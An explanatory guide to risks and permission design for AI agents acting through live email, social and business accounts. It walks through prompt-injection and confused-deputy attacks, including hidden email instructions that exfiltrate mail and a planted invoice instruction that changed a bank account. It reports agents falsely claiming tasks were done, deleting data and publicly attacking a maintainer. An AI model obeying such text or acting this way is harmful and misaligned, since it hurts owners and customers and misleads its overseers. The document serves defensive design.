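# AI agents with write access to live social and business accounts: risks, scheduled actions and permission design

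## How an AI agent comes to act through a real account

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model calls tools, reads the results and continues. A tool is any function the software lets the model use, such as searching an inbox or publishing a post. Since late 2025, people have been connecting these agents to their own email, social and business accounts. The connected agents often have write access, which means they can change an account or act through it by posting, sending messages, deleting, paying or altering settings.

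The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, uses it for a system that performs goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf with external tools. For an account holder, the important difference from a chatbot is who sends what the model writes. When a chatbot drafts an email, a person decides whether to send it. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an agent as able, in theory, to receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

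The owner is the person or organisation that the account belongs to and that the agent acts for. An outsider is anyone else whose words can reach the agent, including honest customers as well as thieves.

### The path of one action

Suppose a small shop sells mugs through an Instagram business account and has an agent to answer its messages. WhatsApp Business describes a similar product, the Meta Business Agent, which responds to customers and is offered at first to selected businesses on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. In this example, the shop has also given its agent a tool for refunds. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken and asks for the money back.

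The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, fetches the message and passes it to the model as text, along with the owner's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools. The model has no direct connection to the shop's account and can only produce more text. That text can include replies and tool calls. A tool call is a short structured passage that names one tool and fills in the details it needs, such as an order number for the order-lookup tool. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again with the order details included and proposes a refund of 18 euros.

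So far no money has moved. The harness can reject the proposal, hold it for a person or send it on. To send it on, the harness attaches a credential, which is whatever the payment service accepts as proof of the right to act. The service checks that the credential is valid and covers refunds, and that the payment exists. It cannot check whether the mug was broken or who first proposed the refund. The service then returns the money and records the refund as made by the shop. The harness passes the confirmation to the model, which calls another tool to tell the customer, and that message goes out under the shop's name.

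Because everything the agent does passes through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum calls it a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. The harness can also keep the credential away from the model. According to *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch announcement for its personal agent, Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. In looser set-ups, an agent allowed to open any file on a computer can also read the credentials stored there.

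The service treats what an agent does through an account as the owner's act, and the owner bears the consequences. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. A service may log which application sent a request, which can help in a later investigation, but a shop's customers see only that the action came from the shop.

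An agent's report of what it did is a poor substitute for the service's record. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that held email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent, told to keep something confidential but lacking a tool to delete email, disabled its whole email client without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. The study was exploratory and gives no rate for such errors.

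### What a credential permits

Credentials differ a good deal in how much access they give. Examples include the password to a shop's Instagram account and the session cookie that a browser keeps after the owner logs in. Because of that cookie, an agent that controls a logged-in browser can generally do whatever the owner could do by hand in that window.

An OAuth token is a revocable credential, narrower than a password, that a service issues to an application so that the application can act for a user without having the user's password. A shop's owner, for example, might press "allow" on a consent page to let a scheduling app publish to the shop's page, then withdraw that permission a month later without changing the password.

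A token's scope is the list of actions it permits. A token might let an agent read the comments on the shop's page but not reply to them. Shapira and colleagues give the example that an owner can use an OAuth token to grant an agent read-only access to Google Calendar. They contrast this with installing the same agent software on a personal computer, where by default it can access all the machine's files, credentials and services.

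A token's scope specifies which kinds of action it permits, but not the reasons for which they may be taken. A token that permits refunds works for false claims as well as true ones. A token that permits sending email allows any text to be sent to any address, unless the service or the harness adds a further rule. A narrow scope therefore limits what a misled agent can do, but does not stop someone from misleading it.

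### How outsiders' words reach the controls

Untrusted content is any text or image the agent reads that could have come from an outsider. A comment under the shop's latest post and the message about the broken mug are both untrusted content. Most of what a customer-service agent receives is untrusted, and the agent has to read it to do its job.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model reading it follow someone other than its owner or developer. For instance, a message that looks like a complaint might lead a shop's agent to send a stranger other customers' addresses. The owner's instructions and the customer's words reach the model together as text, and the Frontier Model Forum traces the attack to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In its brief, the Forum calls the attack direct when a user types the malicious text into the system, and indirect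 when the system retrieves it in a webpage, document or tool output. It gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that lead an email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The problem predates agents, but an agent with write access may carry out a bad action where a chatbot would give a bad answer.

An agent acting through a real account can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a customer who cannot issue refunds from a shop's account might talk the shop's agent into issuing an undeserved one. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the case of a compiler, a program that translates code, which was allowed to write in a protected directory. A user named the billing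 file in that directory as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

An attacker can trick an agent into misusing its access, which is known as a confused deputy problem, through prompt injection. Falsely claiming to be the manager may also be enough. Neither method involves stealing a password. The service receives a genuine credential whose scope covers the action, and the request comes from the usual software, so ordinary login checks find nothing wrong.

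### What changed from the older posting bot

Businesses automated their accounts long before language models. A typical bot publishes the next row of a spreadsheet every morning, or answers any message containing the word "hours" with the opening times. Its code contains every kind of action it can take. An outsider may be able to trigger one of those actions, or get an embarrassing word repeated in a reply, but cannot make the bot issue a refund unless a programmer gave it that ability or the code has a flaw.

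Programmers write an agent's tools, but the model chooses which to use depending on the text it has just read. Unneeded permissions therefore matter far more for an agent than for a simple posting bot. The bot will only post, even if it has the account's full password, while an agent with that password might do anything that its tools and the password together allow, and a sentence in a stranger's message could prompt it.

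Text that an agent reads can prompt harmful behaviour even if nobody wrote it as an attack. Willison (2026) describes a case involving matplotlib, a Python charting library maintained partly by volunteers. A GitHub account, apparently run by an agent, proposed a small performance improvement, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written criticising Shambaugh by name. Willison does not report any injected instructions. The agent's input included a routine rejection, and it responded with a public attack. A fixed posting bot would have needed a programmer to write that response in advance.

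Shapira and colleagues found that their agents, which ran on models from early 2026, seldom took the initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Getting them to act autonomously was more like traditional programming than one might expect, with plain language in place of code. This passivity offers little protection, because an agent that waits for instructions can still take them from the wrong person. Newer models can also complete much longer tasks without help.

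### What a write can do, and what can be undone

A wrong action matters much more when the owner can't undo it. The details vary by service, but the general pattern is fairly consistent.

| Write action | Can the owner undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public post on a social page | Mostly: the owner can delete it | Screenshots, copies and the memory of whoever saw it |
| Private message or email | Sometimes, on services that allow a recall; ordinary email stays with the recipient once it arrives | Anything the recipient has read or forwarded |
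| Deletion of mail, files or posts | Yes, while the service keeps deleted items or the owner has a backup | After that, a permanent loss; a post that the owner publishes again usually lacks its old replies |
| Change to recovery settings (the phone number or address for regaining a lost account) | Yes, while the owner can still sign in | If the owner is locked out, a slow appeal to the service |
| Advertising spend | In part: the owner can stop the campaign | The bill for advertisements that have already run |
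| Refund to a customer | Rarely, once the payment has gone through | A request that the customer pay again |

An agent's action is hard to undo once its effect has left the account. The owner can fix a draft, label or folder that is still in the account, but a sent message is in someone else's inbox and a refund is in someone else's bank account. Purchases fall in between, because a seller may take goods back. When Muse pays through Link, a wallet made by the payments company Stripe, Meta says that eligible purchases come with a return guarantee and free returns.

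Delay can also make an agent's mistake harder to reverse or more expensive, since deleted mail is often recoverable for only a few weeks and an advertising campaign spends more every hour it runs. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, drew wide attention when she described how an OpenClaw agent deleted her data after she gave it access to her email.

Recovery settings deserve more caution than their place in the table suggests. Whoever controls the recovery phone number may be able to reset the password and lock the owner out. The owner then cannot change the number back, which otherwise takes a minute, or reverse anything else. An agent that answers customers or publishes posts has no obvious need to change these settings.

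### Two products in ordinary use

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own devices with a language model of their choice and talk to through messaging apps they already use. Peter Steinberger, a programmer based in Austria, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* recounts how trademark pressure and a later change of mind led to the name changing from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. The documentation lists connections to services including Slack, Discord, Telegram, Signal, iMessage and Gmail. Through the computer it runs on, the agent can also send email, execute commands and operate a browser, on a schedule if the owner wants. A gateway service links the agent to its tools, files and credentials. At the end of August, Franzen's (2026) *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* reported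 that version 2.0 had added shared sessions and role-based permissions so that whole teams could use it.

Nobody has published a reliable count of OpenClaw's users. The project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A star is roughly a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so these figures measure interest among developers. When OpenClaw announced the nonprofit foundation that now looks after the project, it reported 4.5 million "new claws" a week but didn't define a claw. Franzen notes that public excitement peaked in March and had cooled substantially by August. Meanwhile, other companies have built products on the code, including Microsoft's Scout, a line of always-on agents for businesses.

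Muse is Meta's agent of this kind for people who would never install one themselves. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* describes it as modelled on OpenClaw. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, for adults only, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union in December. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and people write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. They can connect it to email, calendars, payments, shopping, health and smart-home services, and for email they choose whether it can only read or also send. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its owner, and it keeps working after the owner closes the app, but Meta has it ask before sensitive steps such as a purchase. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Within weeks of the launch, more than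 3 million people were prompting it at least once a week, according to internal company data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than 4 million were using it in some way, including people who had sent it no prompt that week. Neither figure shows how many users had let it send, delete or pay.

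## Deciding what the agent may read and what it may change

Before issuing any credential, an owner has to decide which inputs, data and actions to combine in one agent. Muse's choice between reading email and also sending it is a small example. The combination matters more than any single item. An agent that can only read strangers' comments is nearly harmless, and so is a refund tool that only the owner can trigger. When one agent has both abilities, a stranger's comment can lead to a refund.

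### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft even if the model obeys the attacker completely, so the owner doesn't have to trust the model to recognise an attack.

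People assemble the trifecta by accident. An email connection alone can supply all three parts, since strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private mail and the agent can send messages. The route by which data leaves may also be hard to spot, because any web request, even one that loads an image, can carry stolen text in its address. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking that route, but they can't do so for a user who combines tools from several suppliers.

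Willison (2026) argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the outgoing channel is generally the easiest of the three to cut. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Cutting the outgoing channel suits a research assistant better than an agent whose job is to post and reply.

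### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, and a stranger who talks a shop's agent into an undeserved refund steals none. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers such cases too. It concerns three properties:

- **[A]** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state (alter a record, a setting or a balance, for example) or communicate externally.

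Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three properties. A session here means one continuous context window, the text a model works from until the software starts it afresh. If a job needs all three in the same session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta took the name from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under that guideline, which appears in *Chromium Docs* and is quoted by Willison (2025), programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

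The session condition may not be enough for agents with a memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious input can persist in an agent's memory and reappear in later decisions. A new session that loads earlier notes may therefore load an attack with them, so an owner should treat notes the agent made after reading strangers' messages as untrusted input.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. If it can do all three, a single spam message could make it leak private mail. Meta describes three safer configurations.

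In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot keeps its access to the inbox and its ability to send, but processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This protection fails if an attacker takes over a friend's mailbox, because the attacker's messages then come from a trusted sender.

In the [AC] configuration, the agent can read mail from anyone and send freely, but it has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests a test environment for training, which is of little use to someone who wants help with a real inbox.

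The [AB] configuration reads everything, but sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This is probably closest to what most people want from an email assistant, but the list of trusted recipients needs some thought, because even the user's own address can be a risk. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could include images from outside websites, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could pass data to an attacker.

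Three more hypothetical agents show the same choices in other jobs:

- A travel assistant [AB] searches the web and holds the user's personal details, so a person confirms each booking or payment. It can also visit only web addresses that trusted sources returned, and none that it constructed itself.
- A research assistant [AC] browses freely and fills in forms, in a sealed-off browser with no saved logins.
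- An internal coding agent [BC] changes a company's live systems, and software filters what it reads by author.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in the context window, and restoring communication would combine that text with access to internal systems and a way to send data out.

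### Public accounts

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked the rule because it covered more than data theft, but he objected to calling the combination of [A] and [C] safe, because an agent that takes in untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data.

Suppose an agent reads the replies to a company's posts and writes new posts, but has no access to anything secret. An outsider who hijacks it can still publish to every follower under the company's name. The delivery firm DPD had a milder problem in January 2024, when it turned off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on request. The Economist, in a passage that Willison quotes, called the abuse of the bot, which could only talk, "annoying rather than costly".

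Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered the objection in a reply that Willison reproduces, explaining that [B] includes any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely but has no access to systems that matter to its user's security. It might run in a tight sandbox, for instance. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

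This clarification makes the rule much stricter for live accounts. If a shop's Instagram account counts as a system that matters, a credential to post there gives the agent both [B] and [C], and reading a stranger's comment adds [A]. An agent that posts to such an account can hardly have [A] and [C] without [B], so the owner must either keep outsiders' text away from the agent or supervise the agent.

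The stricter reading of [B] is the better one for a business, given the damage a hijacked post can do. A looser reading that excludes a marketing page is possible, because Meta's diagram illustrates [B] with private user data, company secrets, production settings and source code, and a marketing page resembles none of these. Ayzenberg's wording also refers to critical security outcomes, which an embarrassing post may not be. But under the looser reading, an owner could let an agent read comments and post unsupervised while keeping to the rule.

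### What the rule leaves out

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges. An agent that reads only its owner's instructions can still refund the wrong order, or delete posts if it was given a permission it never needed. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving software only the access its job requires. It adds that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a person confirms a warning without thinking.

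Meta also concedes that its approach suits some popular uses badly, such as background processes where stopping for a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Much of the appeal of an agent that works overnight is that it can run without stopping for a person. In October 2025, Meta still preferred ordinary software limits and human approval, but it was researching whether other agents could do some of the supervising.

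Some practitioners doubt that many useful agents can stay within two properties. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside context and take action, which is the dangerous combination. He points to pilot projects that failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. This is a good argument against applying the rule to a whole business at once, but a weaker one against applying it to each part of a job, since the parts often need different properties.

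The rule was meant to last only until models could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and there has been progress. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The test covered Claude Code's auto mode, which screens a coding agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. None of 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such mode could catch a malicious software package that arrived as a routine step in a task. The test was also limited to coding, while an agent that serves the public faces plausible lies as well as hidden instructions, so the result gives a shop little reason to relax the rule.

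### An invented shop, action by action

The shop in this example and its figures are invented. It sells candles online and has 12,000 followers. Its owner wants one agent to read 140 public comments and 60 private messages a day, publish three posts a day, answer customers and refund up to $50 without asking. The agent also has to look up orders to answer questions about deliveries. The table assumes that it does all of this in one session.

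| Action | Who can trigger it | Who it reaches | Cost of a bad one | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Anyone who writes to the shop | Nobody, until the details enter a reply | A customer's name and address, if they leak | Not after a leak |
| Publish a post | The owner's timetable, though any commenter may influence the wording | Up to 12,000 followers | Embarrassment and lost customers | Partly: screenshots survive deletion |
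| Reply to a comment | Any commenter | Anyone who opens the post | A public insult or false promise | Partly, as with a post |
| Answer a private message | Anyone who sends one | One person | A false promise, or another customer's details | Rarely, once the person has read it |
| Refund up to $50 | Any customer with a paid order | That customer and the shop | Up to $50 each time | Rarely |

The $50 refund limit is weaker than it looks because it applies to each refund, not to the day's total. If all 60 private messages led to the maximum refund, the shop would lose $3,000. That is unlikely, since each claimant needs a real order, but the owner probably didn't consider a loss that large when setting the limit.

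The posts reach the most people, but the agent needs no input from outsiders to write them. Commenters can influence the posts only because the agent reads comments and writes posts in the same session.

As designed, the agent has all three properties, so under the rule it needs supervision. Checking how it handles each comment or message, at half a minute each, would take the owner 100 minutes a day, perhaps most of the time the agent was supposed to save. It makes more sense to divide the job first and see which parts still need a person.

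### Splitting the shop's agent

The posts are easy to separate. One agent writes them in its own session from the catalogue, the product photographs and the owner's notes. It never sees a comment, which makes it a [BC] agent. Its posts can't respond to what customers are talking about unless the owner puts that in the notes.

Customer service is harder because it requires reading what customers write. The owner can divide the work between a reader, which sees the messages but has no credentials, and a writer, which can act but sees only a short form. Willison proposed a version of this split in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that the acting model in that version may receive untrusted material only as variables whose contents it cannot read. For example, the shop's writer could have the software forward message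 118 to the owner without seeing its text.

The shop's reader is a model with no tools and no order records. It handles one message at a time, starts afresh for each, and fills in four fields:

- topic: delivery, damage, return, product question or other;
- order number: digits, or blank;
- product: a name from the catalogue, or blank;
- refund requested: yes or no.

Ordinary software checks the form and sends the owner anything that doesn't fit, along with every message marked "other". It takes the sender's identity from the messaging service, never from the reader, and confirms that the order belongs to that sender. The writer then receives the form and can look up that one order, refund up to $50 on it and reply to that one customer.

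Suppose a customer writes that a candle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The reader returns "damage", the order number, the candle's name and "yes" for a refund request. The writer finds an order for $28, refunds it and sends an apology. Suppose another message contains a hidden instruction to send out other customers' addresses. Even if the reader obeys, it has no addresses and no means of sending them, and the form has no field for the instruction. The attacker can still make the reader fill in the form wrongly, which might produce an unhelpful reply or a false refund claim on the attacker's own order.

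The split does not stop a customer who lies about a cracked candle from getting the same form and the same $28 as an honest one. The owner would need another control, such as a daily limit or a person's approval for unusual claims.

The form's fields determine how tightly it restricts an attacker. *L3M* (2026) describes a stricter reader for software bug reports, which passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other output becomes "unclear", as does a failure or a timeout. A hostile page can change only which of the three words gets through, which gives it at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence each time. The shop's form lets more through, but the shop's software can check the values against the catalogue and the order records. Adding a fifth field for a free-text summary would remove much of this protection, because a summary can carry an instruction.

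*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested what happens when free text does get through. In a simulated payments team for a small firm, each of five agents kept to the Rule of Two. But the agent that read suppliers' email passed text to others that could see private records and act, so the team as a whole had all three properties. Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a planted instruction to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7 of those. No money went to the attacker, because the team had already approved each invoice against the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

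Alhindi then replaced the email agent with ordinary parsing software that passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent and no account changed. The experiment used a single attack email and GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so 7 in 40 doesn't show how often a current agent would follow the instruction. The second result depends much less on the model, because the instruction never reached an agent.

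The candle shop can't copy this fix exactly. Invoices have predictable fields, but customers write however they like, so the shop has to use a model as its reader, and an attacker may fool that model. The form the reader fills in limits what it can pass on, but a fooled reader can still fill it in with false answers.

### The usefulness lost

Strictly separating the part of an agent that reads from the part that acts can make the agent useless. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured this on software repairs, using bug reports with planted attacks. An undefended agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of the tasks and carried out the attacker's instruction in 97.0% of them. When the part that read the report could pass no information to the acting part, the attack success rate and the task completion rate both fell to zero, because the acting part had no description of the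 bug it was supposed to fix.

Hu and colleagues then let the reading part send hints of up to 100 characters, which a detector screened for attacks. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks and resisted all the standard attacks, although attacks designed around the hints succeeded in 4.7% of tasks. On AgentDojo, a test set of simulated office and personal tasks, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 200-character hints did about as well overall as one without the separation. But on the workplace-chat tasks, which most resemble a shop's messages, the completion rate fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

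Short hints would give the candle shop warmer and more exact replies than a form can, but they would also let some of an attacker's words reach the agent that pays refunds. Because money is involved, the form is the safer choice, even though the service is duller. For example, a customer who explains that the cracked candle was for a funeral gets the standard apology, and if a message is about two orders, one of them gets lost. If 50 of the day's 200 comments and messages end up with the owner, reading them at half a minute each takes 25 minutes.

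The owner can recover some of this for product questions. Another agent could read a private question in full and answer it freely, provided it sees only the public catalogue and the software sends its answer only to the person who asked. Someone who hijacks that agent can do little more than make it send them bad answers. They can still publish a screenshot of those answers, as the DPD case suggests, but they cannot reach the order records or the refunds.

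## Issuing, storing and revoking the agent's credentials

The candle shop's agents need different access now that they do different jobs. The posting agent has to publish the posts it writes, while the writer has to look up orders, pay refunds and send replies. The reader needs no credential. If the owner gave the posting agent the shop's main password, anyone who obtained that password could also reach the orders and refunds, so splitting the job would have achieved very little.

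### Four kinds of credential

Most owners will give the agent a password, a logged-in browser, an API key or an OAuth token. An API is the interface a service offers to other software, and an API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to identify the account.

| Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts | How the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Nearly everything the owner can do | Until someone changes it | Change it, then sign out any open sessions |
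| Browser session | Whatever the owner could do in that window | Hours to months, depending on the service | Sign the session out from the account's security page |
| API key | Often everything the API offers, though some services issue restricted keys | Usually until someone deletes it | Delete the key in the service's settings |
| OAuth token | The actions in its scope | Often an hour or two, but renewable for months or years | Remove the application from the account's list of connected apps |

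A password is the easiest credential to give an agent and the most awkward to revoke, because changing it also locks out colleagues and any other software that used it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that sharing credentials creates gaps in accountability. If the owner and the agent share a password, the service's records may not show which of them deleted a post. Sharing a browser session creates the same problem and may also let the agent open the account's settings, although many services ask for the password again before a major change.

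On many services, though not all, API keys give the broad, unscoped access that NIST describes. Stripe, for example, lets a business create a restricted key and choose no access, read access or write access for each type of record.

API keys, session cookies and most OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds a copy. Some services can tie a token to a cryptographic key on the machine that requested it, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. NIST recommends one such method, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, but the service has to support it.

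Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, points out that an employee who gives Muse an API key creates no OAuth grant. Security tools that watch only for OAuth grants will therefore miss the connection, so the company has to check the service's own audit trail or its records of new keys.

An OAuth token is the best choice wherever a service offers one with a suitable scope. A restricted API key is the second choice. A logged-in browser makes sense only for a service with no API, and preferably with an account that contains little else.

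### From the consent page to the refresh token

Suppose the candle shop's owner connects the posting agent to an account on X. The details vary, but a typical connection goes like this:

1. The agent's software invents a random secret. It sends the owner's browser to X's consent page with a list of the scopes it wants and a scrambled version of the secret.
2. The owner signs in on X's own page, so the agent's software never receives the password. The owner reads the list and presses "allow".
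3. X sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
4. The software returns the code to X along with the original secret. X checks the secret against the scrambled version, which stops anyone who intercepted the code from using it.
5. X issues an access token, which the software attaches to each request, and sometimes a refresh token as well.
6. When the access token expires, the software presents the refresh token and receives a new access token. The owner doesn't have to be there.

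The last step makes scheduled work possible. X's access tokens last two hours by default, and Google's usually last about one. If the owner connects the agent to X at nine in the evening and schedules a post for seven the next morning, the first access token will have expired eight hours before the post is due. Without a refresh token, the owner would have to approve access again before the agent could post.

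On X, the software must request this lasting access as a separate permission. An owner who uses an agent only while at the computer doesn't need it. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents may keep working long after the user first interacts with them, which makes refresh tokens particularly important.

Refresh tokens are also more valuable to a thief than access tokens, because they can be used to get new access tokens until someone revokes them. A stolen X access token works for at most two hours. Some services limit this risk by replacing the refresh token each time the software uses it. If an old one is used again, that reuse shows that two parties hold copies, and the service can cancel the whole connection.

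A refresh token may also stop working unexpectedly. Google cancels one after six months without use, and it cancels one that covers Gmail when the owner changes the account's password. Either can stop the agent's scheduled runs. Many API keys and some OAuth tokens keep working after a password change, which is probably more dangerous because the owner may wrongly believe that the new password has cut the agent off.

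Deleting the agent's app from a phone doesn't revoke its tokens. The owner has to remove the connection at the service that issued them. Even then, an access token may keep working until it expires if the service doesn't check for revocation on every request.

### How finely real services divide actions

The scopes a service offers limit how narrow a token can be. The table is based on 2025 developer documentation from Google, X and Meta. Services revise their scopes, so an owner should rely on the consent page rather than the table when granting access.

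| Service | A modest job | What the same permission also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Save a draft reply | Sending that draft, or any other message |
| Gmail | Archive old newsletters | Reading all mail, sending new mail and moving messages to the bin |
| X | Publish a post | Deleting the account's existing posts |
| Facebook Page | Publish a post | Editing and deleting the Page's posts |
| Instagram business account | Answer a comment | Hiding and deleting comments |
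| Meta advertising account | Pause a campaign | Starting campaigns and raising budgets |

Some platforms divide permissions in useful ways. Gmail has a permission to send mail without reading any, which would suit an agent that sends a weekly newsletter. X has separate permissions for posts and private messages, and another just for hiding and unhiding replies. Meta separates reading advertising reports from managing the ads, so an agent that writes a weekly summary of results doesn't need a token that can spend money.

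The first row is the most awkward for a cautious owner. Many owners want an agent to draft emails for a person to check and send, but Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending. The owner can leave the sending tool out of the harness, so the model has no direct way to send. But the token still permits sending, so the protection depends on the harness working properly and on nobody copying the token.

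A stricter arrangement gives the agent a read-only token. The agent shows its drafts in its own window, and the owner copies each one into Gmail. Google rejects any attempt to send with that token, whatever goes wrong in the agent's software. Copying ten replies a day takes only a few minutes.

Even read-only access to a shop's inbox may let an agent see what it needs to get into the shop's bank or social accounts, because those services send password-reset links and login codes by email. The owner can have these messages sent to a different address that no agent reads, which is free and worth doing before connecting any agent to email.

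None of the permissions in the table limits how many posts an agent may publish or whom it may write to. NIST points to a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request much more specific permissions, such as paying a stated amount to a stated recipient. Where a service hasn't adopted the standard, the owner has to add such limits outside the token.

### The agent's own identity or the owner's

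An agent can act through the owner's account or have its own account or role. NIST argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. On a business page, the owner might add the agent as a separate user that can publish but can't change settings or remove other people. For email, the owner could give the agent its own mailbox, such as one for order enquiries, and forward only the relevant messages there.

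Giving the agent a separate account makes it easier to tell afterwards what the agent did. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing an action first to the agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the permission. A separate account is also easier to shut off, since the owner can suspend it and carry on working.

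Giving each agent a separate identity lets audit logs show which agent acted, but not whether it acted properly. Enterprise Security Tech, summarising guidance from government cyber agencies, reports that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while looking legitimate in the logs.

Personal accounts often have no separate role that the owner can assign to an agent. An agent that answers messages from the owner's friends can hardly write from a different address. An OAuth token is the best compromise in that case, because the agent still acts as the account owner but the service can record which application made each request.

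A business can go further and issue a different token for each task. The candle shop's posting agent would get a token that can publish to the shop's page but can't open its private messages. The writer would use separate tokens to look up orders, pay refunds and send replies. A thief who stole the publishing token could deface the page but not read messages or move money. The owner could also cancel that token without interrupting customer service.

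Muse has something close to a single-task credential. According to Meta, when Muse pays through Link, the wallet generates a card number that works only once and keeps the customer's real card details hidden. If the shop later leaks that number, a thief cannot use it.

Short expiry helps for a similar reason. The shop's posting agent might run three times a day for a minute each time. If its token never expires, a thief could use it all day, although the agent needs it for only three minutes. If the software instead fetches a one-hour token for each run, a stolen copy becomes useless within the hour. But the software needs a refresh token to get each new access token. If both are stored in the same file, a thief will take both, and the short expiry will provide almost no protection.

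### Keeping the secret away from the model

A long-lived secret is safer in a separate component that the model can't read. This component checks each tool call and attaches the real token before passing the call to the service. Muse works roughly like this. According to Columbus, Meta keeps the credentials for connected services on the user's virtual machine but outside the compartment where the agent runs. A process called Sentinel, which also approves network access, inserts the real token as the request leaves.

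Anything a model reads may end up in something it writes, so a password in the context window could turn up in a reply to a customer or a note for a later session. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that an agent pursuing a goal may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access than its owner intended.

A hijacked agent can still use a secret it can't see. If a customer tricks the candle shop's writer into paying an undeserved refund, the component attaches the payment key as usual and the refund goes through.

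Copying the agent's key gives an attacker much more power than hijacking the agent. A hijacker can act only through the agent's tools, within any limits in the harness, and only until the owner switches the agent off. An attacker with a copy of the key can use it from another computer at any hour, without those limits, until the owner revokes it. Keeping the key hidden is therefore well worth doing, but it doesn't justify giving the agent a broader token.

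Users can also expose credentials to the model by accident. NIST notes that an agent that can ask its user for more information may ask for a password, and whatever the user types into the chat goes straight to the model. The specification for MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, warns against requesting sensitive information this way. An agent with access to an account's settings might also create a new API key and read it from the screen, which is another reason to keep agents out of those settings.

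### Drift, Moltbook and the Muse Mac app

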